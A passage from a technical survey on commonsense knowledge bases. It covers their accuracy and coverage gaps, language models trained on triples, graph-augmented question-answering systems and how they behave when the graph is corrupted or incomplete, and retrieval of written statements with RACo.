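Real programs search for triples related to the question instead of picking them at random, but a search that ranks triples only by relevance doesn't filter out false ones. The count of 7.7 million also overstates what TransOMCS adds, since more than 2.2 million of its triples have "I", "you", "he", "we" or "they" as the head.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgments to separate good triples from bad. It was right 73.2% of the time on a test set where guessing would score 50%. Keeping only the triples it ranked highest improves accuracy, but the audits disagree about how much. Zhang and colleagues' raters accepted 56% of all triples, 74% of the top tenth and 87% of the top hundredth. Hwang and colleagues got 41.7%, 49.1% and 65.3% for the same groups. Zhang and colleagues checked only 100 triples per group,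 which leaves a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, but they also required four out of five raters to agree, a stricter rule that should have lowered their scores. *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* reports 51.4% for the whole knowledge base. Across the three checks, then, between 44% and 58% of the triples in TransOMCS were judged wrong, with the highest figure coming from the largest check.

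Careful filtering can improve accuracy with a smaller loss of useful facts. The same 2021 paper describes ASCENT++, a knowledge base that a program extracted from 365 million web articles in about three days. Before the last cleaning step, it had 7.5 million triples, and raters judged 82.2% of a sample to be at least sometimes true. That step removed statements that a language model found improbable, vague phrases such as "this case", and all but the 1,000 most frequent triples for each subject. This left 2 million triples and raised the share to 88.4%, almost the same as ConceptNet's score in the audit by Hwang and colleagues. Few useful facts were lost, as the next comparison shows.

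### How much the bases miss

*Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* also measured missing facts, using 22,600 short sentences in which people had described 638 common concepts. A program turned each sentence s and each triple t into vectors v_s and v_t, and counted the sentence as present in the base if, for at least one triple,

cos(v_s, v_t) ≥ τ.

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Only exact matches count with τ = 1, but "elephant eats grass" can match "elephant feeds on grasses" with τ = 0.96.

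| Knowledge base | Triples | At least sometimes true | Sentences found, exact match | Sentences found, near match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 0.5 million | 96.0% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| TupleKB | 0.3 million | 92.0% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| ASCENT++ | 2.0 million | 88.4% | 8.0% | 17.5% |
| Quasimodo | 6.3 million | 67.8% | 10.9% | 21.9% |
| TransOMCS | 18.5 million | 51.4% | 9.1% | 19.7% |

Even counting near matches, ConceptNet covered only about one in eighteen of the sentences people wrote about everyday concepts, and no knowledge base in the table covered as many as a quarter. Size alone didn't help much. TransOMCS has nine times as many triples as ASCENT++ but covered only slightly more of the sentences. Without its cleaning step, ASCENT++ covered 22.1%, so discarding 5.5 million triples lowered its coverage by less than five percentage points.

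These figures overstate the gaps, because a fact that is worded differently enough counts as missing even at the lower threshold. They also weight every sentence equally, even if no one would ever ask a question that depends on it.

Another way to look for gaps is to compare bases with each other. If two bases each contained most of everyday knowledge, they would share many triples. Hwang and colleagues matched the relations by hand and simplified the phrases by removing capitals, punctuation, common function words, grammatical endings and mentions of PersonX, so that ATOMIC's "PersonX eats breakfast" matched ConceptNet's "eat breakfast". They found only 0.3% of ConceptNet's triples in ATOMIC. They found 45.6% in ATOMIC-2020, but largely because they had copied 172,000 selected ConceptNet triples into it. They found 5.5% in TransOMCS, which uses ConceptNet's relations and is about 60 times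 the size of ConceptNet's commonsense part.

The comparison matches strings, so it understates how much meaning the bases share. For example, simplifying the strings this way doesn't turn "buy food" into "purchase groceries". In the comparison with human-written sentences, switching from exact to near matches multiplied ConceptNet's score by almost five. If string matching missed shared facts at the same rate here, the overlap between ConceptNet and ATOMIC would still be only about 1.5%. Much of the difference is intentional, since ATOMIC covers social events and ConceptNet mostly covers words and physical things. The low overlap therefore doesn't measure how well either base covers its own subject.

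### A gap in one subject area

A study of a single subject can show what kinds of facts are missing. In *Matching Tasks with Industry Groups for Augmenting Commonsense Knowledge*, Singh, Pawar and Palshikar (2025) looked at what companies in different industries do, such as insurers selling insurance products. They collected the 1,372 CapableOf triples in ConceptNet about organisations of any kind. Checking these by hand, they found 138 that described a task of some industry.

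Those 138 were unevenly distributed across the 24 industry groups. Consumer services, which includes hotels and restaurants, had 45, retailing had 29 and banks had 16. Ten groups had none, including energy, transportation and real estate. This fits the way ConceptNet grew, since volunteers know what a restaurant or a shop does from being customers, and few of them have dealt with a semiconductor manufacturer.

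Singh and colleagues then extracted tasks from about 30,000 news items from Reuters and the technology site TechCrunch. One model picked out phrases that described tasks, and other programs assigned them to industries and removed details such as names and dates. Another model scored how typical each task was of its industry, and the researchers kept one representative from each cluster of similar tasks. This produced 2,339 triples with a precision of 0.86, so about 2,000 should be correct, which is about fifteen times as many correct triples of this type as ConceptNet had.

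Precision was also uneven, at 0.97 for media and entertainment but only 0.30 for utilities. Singh and colleagues could not estimate how many tasks their method had missed, and looked at only one relation. Some of their triples, such as banks lending overnight money, are closer to business knowledge than to common sense. The count for ConceptNet may also be slightly too low, because the search identified organisations using ConceptNet's own IsA and Synonym triples. Still, the result agrees with the more general observation in *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2025) that even knowledge graphs with billions of facts contain only a tiny fraction of what can be found in the text behind search engines and language models.

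### How many benchmark questions ConceptNet covers

For question answering, the most useful figure would be the share of questions for which the knowledge base contains the necessary facts. Only a few researchers have tried to measure it. *CommonsenseVIS* (2023) reports a check of 100 random CommonsenseQA questions. A program retrieved ConceptNet triples connecting the concepts in each question and its answers, and a specialist in language processing judged that these covered the knowledge needed for 91 of the 100 questions.

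One of the failures was the question "The potato might be the official vegetable of what?" The answer is Maryland, but ConceptNet had no path from "potato" to either "Maryland" or "official vegetable". Another question was where the newest baseball stadium is. ConceptNet linked baseball stadiums to several places but did not record which stadium was newest, and any such fact would eventually go out of date.

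The 91% figure is favourable to ConceptNet because crowdworkers wrote the questions from its triples. It also comes from one person's judgment of a small sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 84% to 95%, and another judge might set a higher standard. A path from the question to the right answer also may not rule out the wrong ones, as the fox and hen house example showed.

The result was very different for the questions that Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) used in *ProtoQA*, which are in the style of the American game show Family Feud. One asks for things people tend to do at home before going to work. The researchers put each question to 100 people and sorted the answers into clusters, such as showering or having breakfast. They then checked whether ConceptNet had a triple linking a keyword from the question to a keyword from an answer in the cluster. It did for only 24.3%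 of the clusters.

This test could overstate coverage because it counted any link between two keywords, relevant or not, or understate it because it missed relevant triples that used other words. Boratko and colleagues found that answers from a new group of people matched only 46.5% of the clusters in a similar analysis, so 100% was not a realistic target. The gap between 91% and 24.3% is in the expected direction, but the two audits are too different for the gap to measure how much CommonsenseQA favors ConceptNet.

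### COMET and triples written on demand

Missing triples matter less if a program can write them when it needs them. The language model COMET does this after further training on a knowledge base. The training shows it the head and relation of a triple and adjusts its parameters θ to increase

p_θ(tail | head, relation).

COMET can generate "have energy" from the head "take a nap" and the relation Causes. The head can be any phrase, even one that isn't in the knowledge base.

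Hwang and colleagues tested language models on 5,000 pairs of a head and a relation, using only heads that had not occurred in training. Raters judged the generated tails as they had judged the stored triples. They accepted 84.5% of the tails from a COMET model with about 400 million parameters, trained on ATOMIC-2020. They accepted 73.0% from GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind with 175 billion parameters, after it was given a few examples in its input. Training on triples raised the acceptance rate for the smaller GPT2-XL from 36.6% to 72.5%.

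Training made the most striking difference for HinderedBy, the relation for obstacles. Raters found only 1.3% of the untrained GPT2-XL's answers plausible, compared with 85% of COMET's. The heads in the test were new, so COMET cannot simply have memorised the tails. Hwang and colleagues suggest that training may mostly teach a model to express knowledge it already learned from ordinary text.

The quality of the training triples mattered more than their number. The same kind of model produced acceptable tails 23.8% of the time for TransOMCS heads after training on over 5 million TransOMCS triples, and 75.5% of the time for ConceptNet heads after training on about 265,000 ConceptNet triples.

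COMET also becomes less reliable when it generates more tails per pair. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier version on 1,200 familiar pairs and found that 90% of its triples were plausible with one tail per pair, but only 44% with ten. When the heads came from web text and the relations were chosen at random, the share was 47% with one tail and 27% with ten, though some of those pairs may have had no sensible tail. *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* generated five tails per pair with the ATOMIC-2020 version. The tails for what an elephant is capable of included "climb tree" and "eat elephant". COMET thus gives an answer where a stored base would have none, but a program using it can't distinguish a missing fact from a wrong one.

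Later researchers used large models to produce the training triples as well. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), GPT-3 wrote the triples and a separate model, the critic, filtered out bad ones. A COMET model trained on the filtered triples was more accurate than both GPT-3 and the COMET model trained on the human-written ATOMIC-2020. Without the critic, it was slightly less accurate than the ATOMIC-2020 model. The resulting knowledge base, ATOMIC-10X, is larger than ATOMIC-2020 and scored higher for accuracy. But when Wang and colleagues used it to train a question-answering model, the results were no better than with the original ATOMIC, and they concluded that the amount of knowledge was not the key factor.

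GPT-3 is now several generations old, so its 73.0% is weak evidence about current models. In *PCoKG*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared newer models on a related task, predicting how people with different personality types would respond to an event. Small models trained on the task, with about a billion parameters or fewer, scored between 25.0 and 31.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. DeepSeek-R1, Doubao 1.6 and o4-mini, each given one example in its input, scored 13 to 14. But language models had written the reference answers, and the small models had trained on more than 468,000 examples in the same style. A large model could give an equally sensible answer in other words and score low, so the comparison doesn't show which models know more about everyday life.

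## Attaching a knowledge graph to a language model

Training on triples, as with COMET, puts the contents of a knowledge base into a model's parameters. A program can also leave the graph outside the model and look up the part relevant to each question. KagNet, MHGRN, QA-GNN and GreaseLM, which date from 2019 to 2022, do this and use a second neural network to process the graph. In more recent systems, a large language model takes triples as text input and chooses which part of the graph to retrieve next.

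### The pipeline on one question

*Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the older method with a CommonsenseQA question about where a child is likely to sit at a desk. The options include schoolroom, library and office building.

A program first matches the words of the question and of one option with nodes in ConceptNet. For the option "schoolroom", it finds the question concepts "child", "sit" and "desk" and the answer concept "schoolroom". It then looks for paths between the two groups. One such path is

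child → AtLocation → classroom → Synonym → schoolroom.

The nodes and edges on these paths make up a small subgraph, and the program builds a separate one for each option.

Next, the language model turns the text of the question and the option into a vector s, while the second network turns the subgraph into a vector g. The program joins the two vectors end to end, and a small neural network (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) converts the result into a score for option a:

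ρ(q, a) = MLP([s ; g]).

The option with the highest score is the answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase the probability of the right answer â among the set C of options,

p(â) = exp ρ(q, â) / Σ_{a ∈ C} exp ρ(q, a).

A missing edge matters when the program looks for paths. If ConceptNet had no Synonym edge between "classroom" and "schoolroom", this path would disappear, and the vector g for the right answer would contain less evidence for that answer. "Library" could then get a higher score because of its own edges. The text vector s would stay the same, so a language model that had already learned the right answer might still choose it.

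Irrelevant nodes enter earlier, when the program matches words with concepts. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?" Exact matching finds "sort", which has nothing to do with the question, and "close", which can also mean shutting a door. Both nodes add their own paths to the subgraph. Allowing longer paths finds more indirect connections but also more useless ones, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

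KagNet keeps only paths of up to three edges. It also scores each triple on a path with a link prediction method, multiplies the scores, and drops paths whose product is below a threshold. This filters out implausible triples but not true ones that are irrelevant, because the scores don't depend on the question.

### What the four systems changed

The networks that process the subgraph are mostly graph neural networks. Each node has a vector, and in each round the network updates it using the vectors of the neighbouring nodes. In KagNet, the new vector for node i is

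h′ᵢ = σ(W_self hᵢ + (1/|Nᵢ|) Σ_{j ∈ Nᵢ} W hⱼ),

where Nᵢ is the set of neighbours, W_self and W are matrices of learned values, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. This step ignores the relation on each edge. KagNet brings the relations back in afterwards, when another network reads each path as a sequence of triples. Finally, a mechanism called attention gives each path a weight, so that some paths count for more than others. Lin and colleagues present these weights as a way to see why the system chose an answer. With BERT-large as the language model, KagNet raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 55.8% to 57.2%.

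KagNet processes every path separately, which becomes very slow as subgraphs grow. Feng and colleagues built MHGRN, which passes information along all paths up to a chosen length without listing them. It also learns which relations make sense in sequence, since AtLocation followed by CapableOf, for example, rarely leads to a sensible conclusion. MHGRN raised accuracy from 55.4% to 60.6% with BERT-large, and from 68.7% to 71.1% with RoBERTa-large, a stronger language model from 2019.

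*QA-GNN* (2021) addresses the problem of irrelevant nodes. It adds one node to the subgraph to represent the question and answer option together, and connects that node to the concepts they mention. The language model then rates how relevant every other node is to this text, and the graph network takes these ratings as an additional input.

These three systems do most of their processing of the text and the graph separately. *GreaseLM* (2022) combines them earlier. The lower layers of its language model process the text alone, but the upper layers repeatedly mix the representations of the text and the graph, so each can influence how the model interprets the other.

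All four systems need training on questions with known answers, because the graph network has to learn which paths matter. KagNet can work with a frozen language model, but MHGRN trains the language model together with the graph network. MHGRN's gains therefore don't show what a graph would add to a frozen model.

### What happens when the graph is scrambled

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether such systems depend on the facts in the graph. They trained MHGRN with BERT-base on the intact ConceptNet, fixed all the parameters, then corrupted the graph in several ways and tested the system again.

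| Graph during the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (language model trained alone) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Intact ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between random edges | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced with the least plausible ones | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Edges redirected to other concepts | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a learned method | 55.5% | 67.7% |
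| Graph vector g set to zero | 54.0% | 66.4% |

The OpenBookQA results are hard to explain if the graph helped by supplying missing facts. With only ten edges left in all of ConceptNet, almost every subgraph was empty, but accuracy fell by just 0.4 percentage points. Even with g set to zero, the system kept 4.4 of the 6 points it had gained over the language model alone. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the facts available during the test. Training with a graph attached may have improved the language model's own parameters, but Raman and colleagues didn't test this.

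On CommonsenseQA, every simple corruption of the graph eliminated the gain, and deleting the edges made the system perform worse than a language model with no graph. The system clearly used the graph here, which fits the fact that crowdworkers wrote the benchmark's questions from ConceptNet triples.

For the learned corruption, Raman and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to find replacement relations that made the triples implausible but kept the system's answers right. The triples' average plausibility fell from 0.94 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the system kept 2.1 of the 3.8 points it had gained from the graph. They conclude that these systems don't use a graph as a person would. However, the method had access to the right answers during training, so it could search for whichever relations pushed the system towards them. The result shows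 that meaningless edges can help the system, but it doesn't show that the system ignores meaningful ones.

The same study casts doubt on using paths as explanations. Raman and colleagues took 30 questions from each benchmark that MHGRN had answered correctly and extracted the path with the highest weight for each answer option. Three people rated whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and option. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the intact graph averaged about 0.36 for making sense on both benchmarks. They averaged 0.08 for relevance on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. Some paths were good, such as one linking "print" to "handwritten" through the Antonym relation, for a question about someone who wanted his cards to be more personal.

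The raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. They also saw paths for the wrong options, and a question may have no relevant path to a wrong answer. But the scores are so low that the raters probably found many paths for the right options irrelevant too.

### A system that only counts edges

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN Is a Counter?*, examined which parts of a graph network matter for accuracy. They retrained KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN with a method that removes unneeded parameters. In all three systems, the method could remove the part that processes the initial node vectors, which represent each concept's meaning. In QA-GNN, it could also remove the relevance ratings. It had to keep the part that encodes the relation on each edge and the types of the nodes at its ends, such as "question concept" or "answer concept".

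They then built a much simpler system, the Graph Soft Counter. It gives each edge a weight w between 0 and 1, which depends only on the relation and the two node types. As in QA-GNN, an extra node z stands for the whole question and option. Every node starts with the value 0. In each round, each edge adds the value of the node it comes from to its own value, and each node then takes the sum of its incoming edges. After two rounds, the value of z is

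g = Σ_{j → z} (w_{jz} + Σ_{k → j} w_{kj}),

where j stands for the concepts connected to z, and k for the nodes with edges to j. This is a weighted count of the edges around the concepts mentioned in the question and option. The system adds it to a score that the language model gives the text.

The counter worked best when the subgraph contained only concepts mentioned in the question and option. For the question about the desk, such a subgraph doesn't include "classroom", so the counter doesn't use the path that seemed to explain the answer. It can register an AtLocation edge between a question concept and an answer concept, but it can't identify the concepts.

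| Graph part, with RoBERTa-large | Trained parameters in the graph part | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.0% | not reported |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5% | 70.3% |

An even simpler version, which counted how often each kind of edge occurred and fed the totals to a small network, scored 74.1% on CommonsenseQA. On the official CommonsenseQA test set, the Graph Soft Counter and QA-GNN scored almost the same, at 76.2% and 76.1%. On OpenBookQA, the language model without a graph had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between training runs, which is more than MHGRN's gain. These results suggest that counting edges works at least as well as the more elaborate networks.

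### What this implies about coverage

If a system mainly counts edges, adding a missing fact to the graph helps only by changing a count. A new AtLocation edge would raise an answer's score by the same amount whether it led to "schoolroom", the right answer, or "library", a wrong one. Better coverage therefore helps only if it adds more edges for right answers than for wrong ones.

The way CommonsenseQA was built may explain why counting works there. Four of the five options share a ConceptNet relation to the concept in the question, but the fifth often has no such edge. A counter could learn to rule out that option, which would raise the accuracy of random guessing from 20% to 25%. This explanation is speculative, and it wouldn't account for the counter's gain on OpenBookQA.

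Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that larger subgraphs, which gave the systems more of the facts already in ConceptNet, didn't help. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 74.5% with only the mentioned concepts and 73.9% with up to 256 nodes.

The two studies don't show whether coverage would matter more for a system that used the content of the facts. They also don't show what would happen with a more complete graph, or with one that was sparse from the start. Raman and colleagues corrupted the graph only after training, when the system had already adapted to the intact version.

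Experiments that give a model triples as text suggest that the triples' content can matter. *Exploring the Influence of Relevant Knowledge for Natural Language Generation Interpretability* (Martínez-Murillo, Moreda and Lloret, 2025) tested the language model T5-Large on 993 sets of concepts from CommonGen. The model wrote one sentence for each set without help and another after receiving up to five ConceptNet triples per concept. In 121 cases, the triples turned a bad sentence into a sensible one. The researchers then removed the 40% of triples that seemed most useful in those cases. The number of sentences that made sense and used all the concepts fell from 111 to 8.

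The 121 cases overstate the effect because the researchers chose them from the sentences that improved with the triples. They are only 12% of the full set, and some other sentences may have got worse. The remaining triples could also mislead the model. For the concepts "look", "watch" and "window", the triples for "watch" were about wristwatches, and the model left the word out and wrote "A man is looking at a window."

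### Language models that walk a graph

Current language models can read triples without a specially trained graph network. They can also search the graph step by step, so a program doesn't have to choose the whole subgraph in advance.

*ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025) describes a simple system of this kind, in which the language model stays frozen. The model names a starting node, and a program checks that the node exists and lists its outgoing relations. The model picks a relation, and the program returns the matching triples. The model then selects the useful triples, writes down what follows from them, and either starts another step or stops. Before each new step, the program replaces the earlier exchanges with a summary to keep the input short. At the end, the model answers true or false, or declines to answer.

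Klein and Ohnemus tested the system on 200 questions from *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025), a benchmark of 3,300 questions and claims adapted from CREAK and from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer. Toroghi and colleagues replaced famous people and places with obscure ones and checked that Wikidata contained the facts required. One question is whether most people in New York would be wearing jackets on Rajyavardhan Rathore's birthday. Wikidata supplies the date, but what people wear in New York at that time of year has to come from the language model. In this test, the graph supplies the particular facts and the language model supplies the common sense.

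Without a graph, OpenAI's o1 answered 88% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly but only 67% of the CoLoTa versions. It rarely declined to answer, even when it lacked the facts. Two older systems that combine a language model with Wikidata scored only 13% and 8%. The weaker one translates each question into a database query, which cannot express, for example, what people would wear on someone's birthday.

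| System | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with two examples, no graph | 94% | about 72% | 68% |
| ARK-V1 with Qwen3-8B | 59% | 82% | 49% |
| ARK-V1 with Qwen3-30B | 80% | 93% | 74% |
| ARK-V1 with GPT-5 Mini | 77% | 95% | 73% |
| ARK-V1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 96% | 74% |

The 72% for o1 follows from the other two figures in its row. The clearest difference is that ARK-V1 declined to answer about a quarter of the questions and was usually right about the rest. Its lead across all questions is smaller and harder to interpret, because o1 answered a larger set of questions, and Klein and Ohnemus didn't test the other models without the graph.

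Some of the errors show how a graph can mislead a model. One question was whether any of Mahmoud Dowlatabadi's works are in the same genre as *The Makioka Sisters*, a novel. The answer is yes, because Wikidata lists *Kelidar* as a notable work of his and gives its genre as novel. But Wikidata also has a triple giving Dowlatabadi's own genre as short story, and four of the eight models answered no because they treated that triple as complete. Klein and Ohnemus describe this as conflicting evidence, although both triples can be true, since an author can write both novels and short stories.

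Another question was whether the city where Francesco Renzi was born shares its name with many people. The city is Florence. Most models failed because the triples they retrieved didn't include the fact that Florence is also a person's name. A language model of this size has almost certainly learned that fact, but these models relied on the graph instead. This is a serious weakness for everyday questions, because the graph often lacks facts that the language model has learned.

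### Answering when edges are missing

Recent studies measure how much gaps hurt a model's answers by deleting edges from a graph and asking the same questions again. They mostly use encyclopedic graphs, where a question has a definite answer and researchers know which triples lead to it.

El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, removed 40% of the triples on the paths from the questions to their answers in Freebase. They tested two systems on two sets of factual questions, WebQSP and the more complex CWQ. In Think-on-Graph, a language model follows existing edges. Their own system, XoG, also tries to predict missing edges.

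| Language model and questions | No graph | Think-on-Graph, complete → 40% removed | XoG, complete → 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1% | 86.2% → 78.6% | 87.3% → 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7% | 85.8% → 78.6% | 89.2% → 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0% | 78.0% → 74.1% | 80.5% → 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8% | 72.6% → 68.2% | 77.6% → 68.8% |

In three of the four cases, deleting the triples removed nearly all of Think-on-Graph's advantage over using no graph, and on WebQSP both models did slightly worse than without a graph. Coverage therefore matters much more for a model that follows edges than it did for MHGRN on OpenBookQA.

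XoG recovers part of the loss. It uses the relations common among entities of the same type, so it can include "spouse" as a candidate for a person even when the graph records no spouse. A link prediction method then ranks the possible tail entities, and the language model selects from them. But with GPT-3.5-Turbo on WebQSP, accuracy still fell from 83.7% with the complete graph to 72.3% with 80% of the triples removed, below the 76.0% the same model scored without a graph. At that level of deletion, the right answer was missing from the retrieved paths in 93% of XoG's errors, so better reasoning over those paths would have prevented few of them.

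A system can also fail when the remaining triples still imply the answer. The BRINK benchmark deletes only triples that can be inferred from others. After these deletions, the untrained system that scored best on the complete graph fell from an F1 of 0.81 to 0.40. XoG started lower, at 0.71, but fell only to 0.52. Two systems trained for the task did better on the incomplete graph, scoring 0.62 and 0.68.

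The effect of missing edges depends on which ones are missing as well as how many. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed up to 30% of the edges from each of the small graphs that come with 1,050 questions, then tested 13 systems with the reduced graphs. Removing edges next to the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points on a 100-point scale, and was the most harmful kind of deletion for every system. Removing edges around the concept in the question lowered F1 by at most 4.2 points and often raised it. One older graph network gained 24.1 points, presumably because those edges had been interfering with its predictions.

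For the four language models that read the triples directly, losing edges next to the answer lowered accuracy by 26.7 points when the graph was small but only 7.4 when it was large, probably because larger graphs contain other routes to the answer. A single coverage percentage is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, since it counts edges that lead to the answer the same as edges that only add context.

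These experiments may not predict the effect of gaps in ConceptNet, because its gaps cluster around particular concepts, whereas most deletion tests remove triples at random. The IKGWQ question set is more realistic. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) reports that it was built from new facts that outdated graphs lack. But these facts are about particular entities, and a language model is less likely to know them than commonsense facts such as where people keep bread.

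Systems can also fill gaps without link prediction. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) compares systems that follow existing edges, write missing triples with a language model, or recover them from Wikipedia articles. The articles cover 6,040 entities, chosen because they appear in the questions or on the paths to the answers, so searching them is more likely to find the missing fact than searching an ordinary text collection.

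## Retrieving written statements from a large text store

A sentence can express the comparisons and conditions that triples leave out, and a program can search sentences without matching words to graph nodes or finding paths between them. The main early system that retrieves sentences to answer everyday questions is RACo, which Yu and colleagues built in 2022. Its retriever ranks stored statements by their relevance to a question, and its reader, a language model, answers from the question and the top-ranked statements.

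### Ranking by words and ranking by vectors

BM25, an older ranking formula, scores a text by the words it shares with the question. It gives rare words more weight than common ones and corrects for the length of the text. The search is fast because an index lists the texts containing each word. But BM25 does not measure similarity in meaning. For the question "Where would a guest look for bread?", the statement "People keep loaves in the pantry" scores zero because the two share no words.

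*Noisy Self-Training with Synthetic Queries for Dense Retrieval* (2023) describes the alternative. BM25 in effect represents a text as a very long vector that is almost entirely zeros, with one position for each word in the vocabulary. In dense retrieval, a neural network called an encoder turns the text into a much shorter vector, and training gives texts that belong together similar vectors. RACo uses two encoders and works as follows:

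1. The document encoder E_D turns every statement d in the store into a vector, before any question arrives.
2. The question encoder E_Q turns the question q into a vector of the same length.
3. The program scores each statement with the dot product of the two vectors, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results: sim(q, d) = E_Q(q)ᵀ E_D(d).
4. The k statements with the highest scores go to the reader.

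*RocketQA* (2020) explains that the program can compute the statement vectors in advance because it encodes questions and statements separately. At search time, it only has to encode the question. Each of RACo's encoders is a version of BERT with 110 million parameters and produces vectors of 768 numbers.

To train the encoders, researchers need examples of questions paired with a statement that the retriever should find, d⁺. They also need statements that it should not find, d⁻. The training reduces the loss

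−log [ exp sim(q, d⁺) / (exp sim(q, d⁺) + Σ exp sim(q, d⁻)) ],

where the sum runs over the unwanted statements. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right statement. If the right one has a score of 2 and two wrong ones have scores of 1 and 0, this probability is about 0.67. Raising the right one's score to 4 increases it to about 0.94. This is called contrastive training because only the differences between the scores matter.

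The unwanted statements take almost no work to collect. Dense Passage Retrieval, the method that RACo follows, processes questions in batches and treats the right text for one question as a wrong text for all the others. A batch of 32 questions gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, of which 32 are correct. The best version in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) also added a harder wrong text for each question, which BM25 ranked highly although it didn't contain the answer. Yu and colleagues used only the other statements in the batch.

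### How RACo works

RACo's store contains about 21 million statements, most of them short.

| Part of the store | Statements | Average length | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 3.6 million | 11 words | Open Mind Common Sense, ATOMIC, Wiktionary |
| Benchmark data | 2.9 million | 13 words | Training data from 19 benchmarks |
| Web statements | 14.6 million | 18 words | Text collections released with ARC and QASC, and GenericsKB, a collection of general statements |

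The benchmark data includes the training sets of CommonsenseQA, CommonsenseQA 2.0, OpenBookQA and CREAK, four benchmarks that Yu and colleagues also used to test the system. Training sets can contain questions similar to the test questions, though not the test questions themselves. For example, the store may include one CommonsenseQA question about rivers and the test another. Part of RACo's accuracy could therefore come from this similarity, which a store for everyday use wouldn't have.

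The retriever was harder to train than one for trivia questions. If someone asks where Dante was born, a passage that contains "Florence" is probably useful, so researchers can find training pairs automatically by searching for the answer. In CREAK and CommonsenseQA 2.0, the answer is "true" or "false", and a helpful statement seldom contains either word.

Yu and colleagues trained the retriever on explanations instead. Other researchers had already asked people to explain the right answers to CommonsenseQA questions. For "Where do people go to pray?", the explanation is that people go to a church to pray, and the retriever learns to score this explanation highly for that question. For writing tasks such as CommonGen, they used the reference answer. Given the concepts "dance", "kid" and "room", the retriever learns to find sentences like one about kids dancing around a living room.

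Dutta, Mukherjee and Ghosal (2025) give an example of the effect of this kind of training in *NLKI*. They used part of RACo's store for questions about images, including whether there is a place that is blue and liquid. For that question, a general-purpose retriever found "Water is blue liquid", which repeats the question's words. After training on explanations, the same retriever found statements that the ocean, which is the answer, is blue and that it is a liquid.

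RACo's reader is T5-large, a model with about 770 million parameters. Its encoder reads each retrieved statement separately, together with the question. The decoder, which writes the answer, then draws on all the results at once and can combine facts from several statements. Reading the statements separately reduces computation because the encoder compares every word of its input with every other. If a question and one statement have L words together, reading k such texts joined end to end takes about (kL)² comparisons, while reading them one by one takes about kL². RACo uses ten statements, so reading them separately takes about a tenth as many comparisons.

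### How often the retriever finds the right statement

Yu and colleagues measured how often the human-written reference statement was among the top ten results. On CommonsenseQA, RACo's retriever found it for 65.7% of the questions, BM25, which matches words, for 50.9%, and a dense retriever trained on Wikipedia for only 5.8%. On OpenBookQA, the figures were 85.4%, 60.2% and 37.6%. Dense retrieval is therefore not inherently better than word matching. The Wikipedia retriever had the same design as RACo's but had learned from passages that contain the answers to factual questions.

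The 65.7% figure measures how well the retriever recognises a suitable statement when the store contains one. On CommonsenseQA, the reference statement is an explanation someone wrote for that question, and the test can succeed only if that explanation is in the collection. Nobody has written such an explanation for a new question, so the figure doesn't measure coverage, or how often a store built in advance contains a suitable statement.

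On CommonsenseQA, RACo's retriever found the reference statement for nearly 15 percentage points more questions than BM25 did, but using it instead of BM25 raised answer accuracy by only 1.6 points. BM25 may have found other statements that were just as useful, and the model that reads the statements can often answer correctly without them.

### Accuracy compared with other systems

| System | Outside source | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | CREAK |
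|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | None | 70.1% | 66.0% | 54.6% | 77.3% |
| UNICORN | None | 71.6% | 70.0% | 54.9% | 79.5% |
| QA-GNN | ConceptNet | 73.4% | 67.8% | not reported | not reported |
| GreaseLM | ConceptNet | 74.2% | 66.9% | not reported | 77.5% |
| BM25 with the same reader | RACo's store | 74.1% | 67.8% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| RACo | RACo's store | 75.8% | 71.3% | 61.8% | 84.2% |

UNICORN is T5 with extra training on six commonsense benchmarks. RACo scored highest on all four tests. Even simple word matching over its store did about as well as the best graph system on CommonsenseQA.

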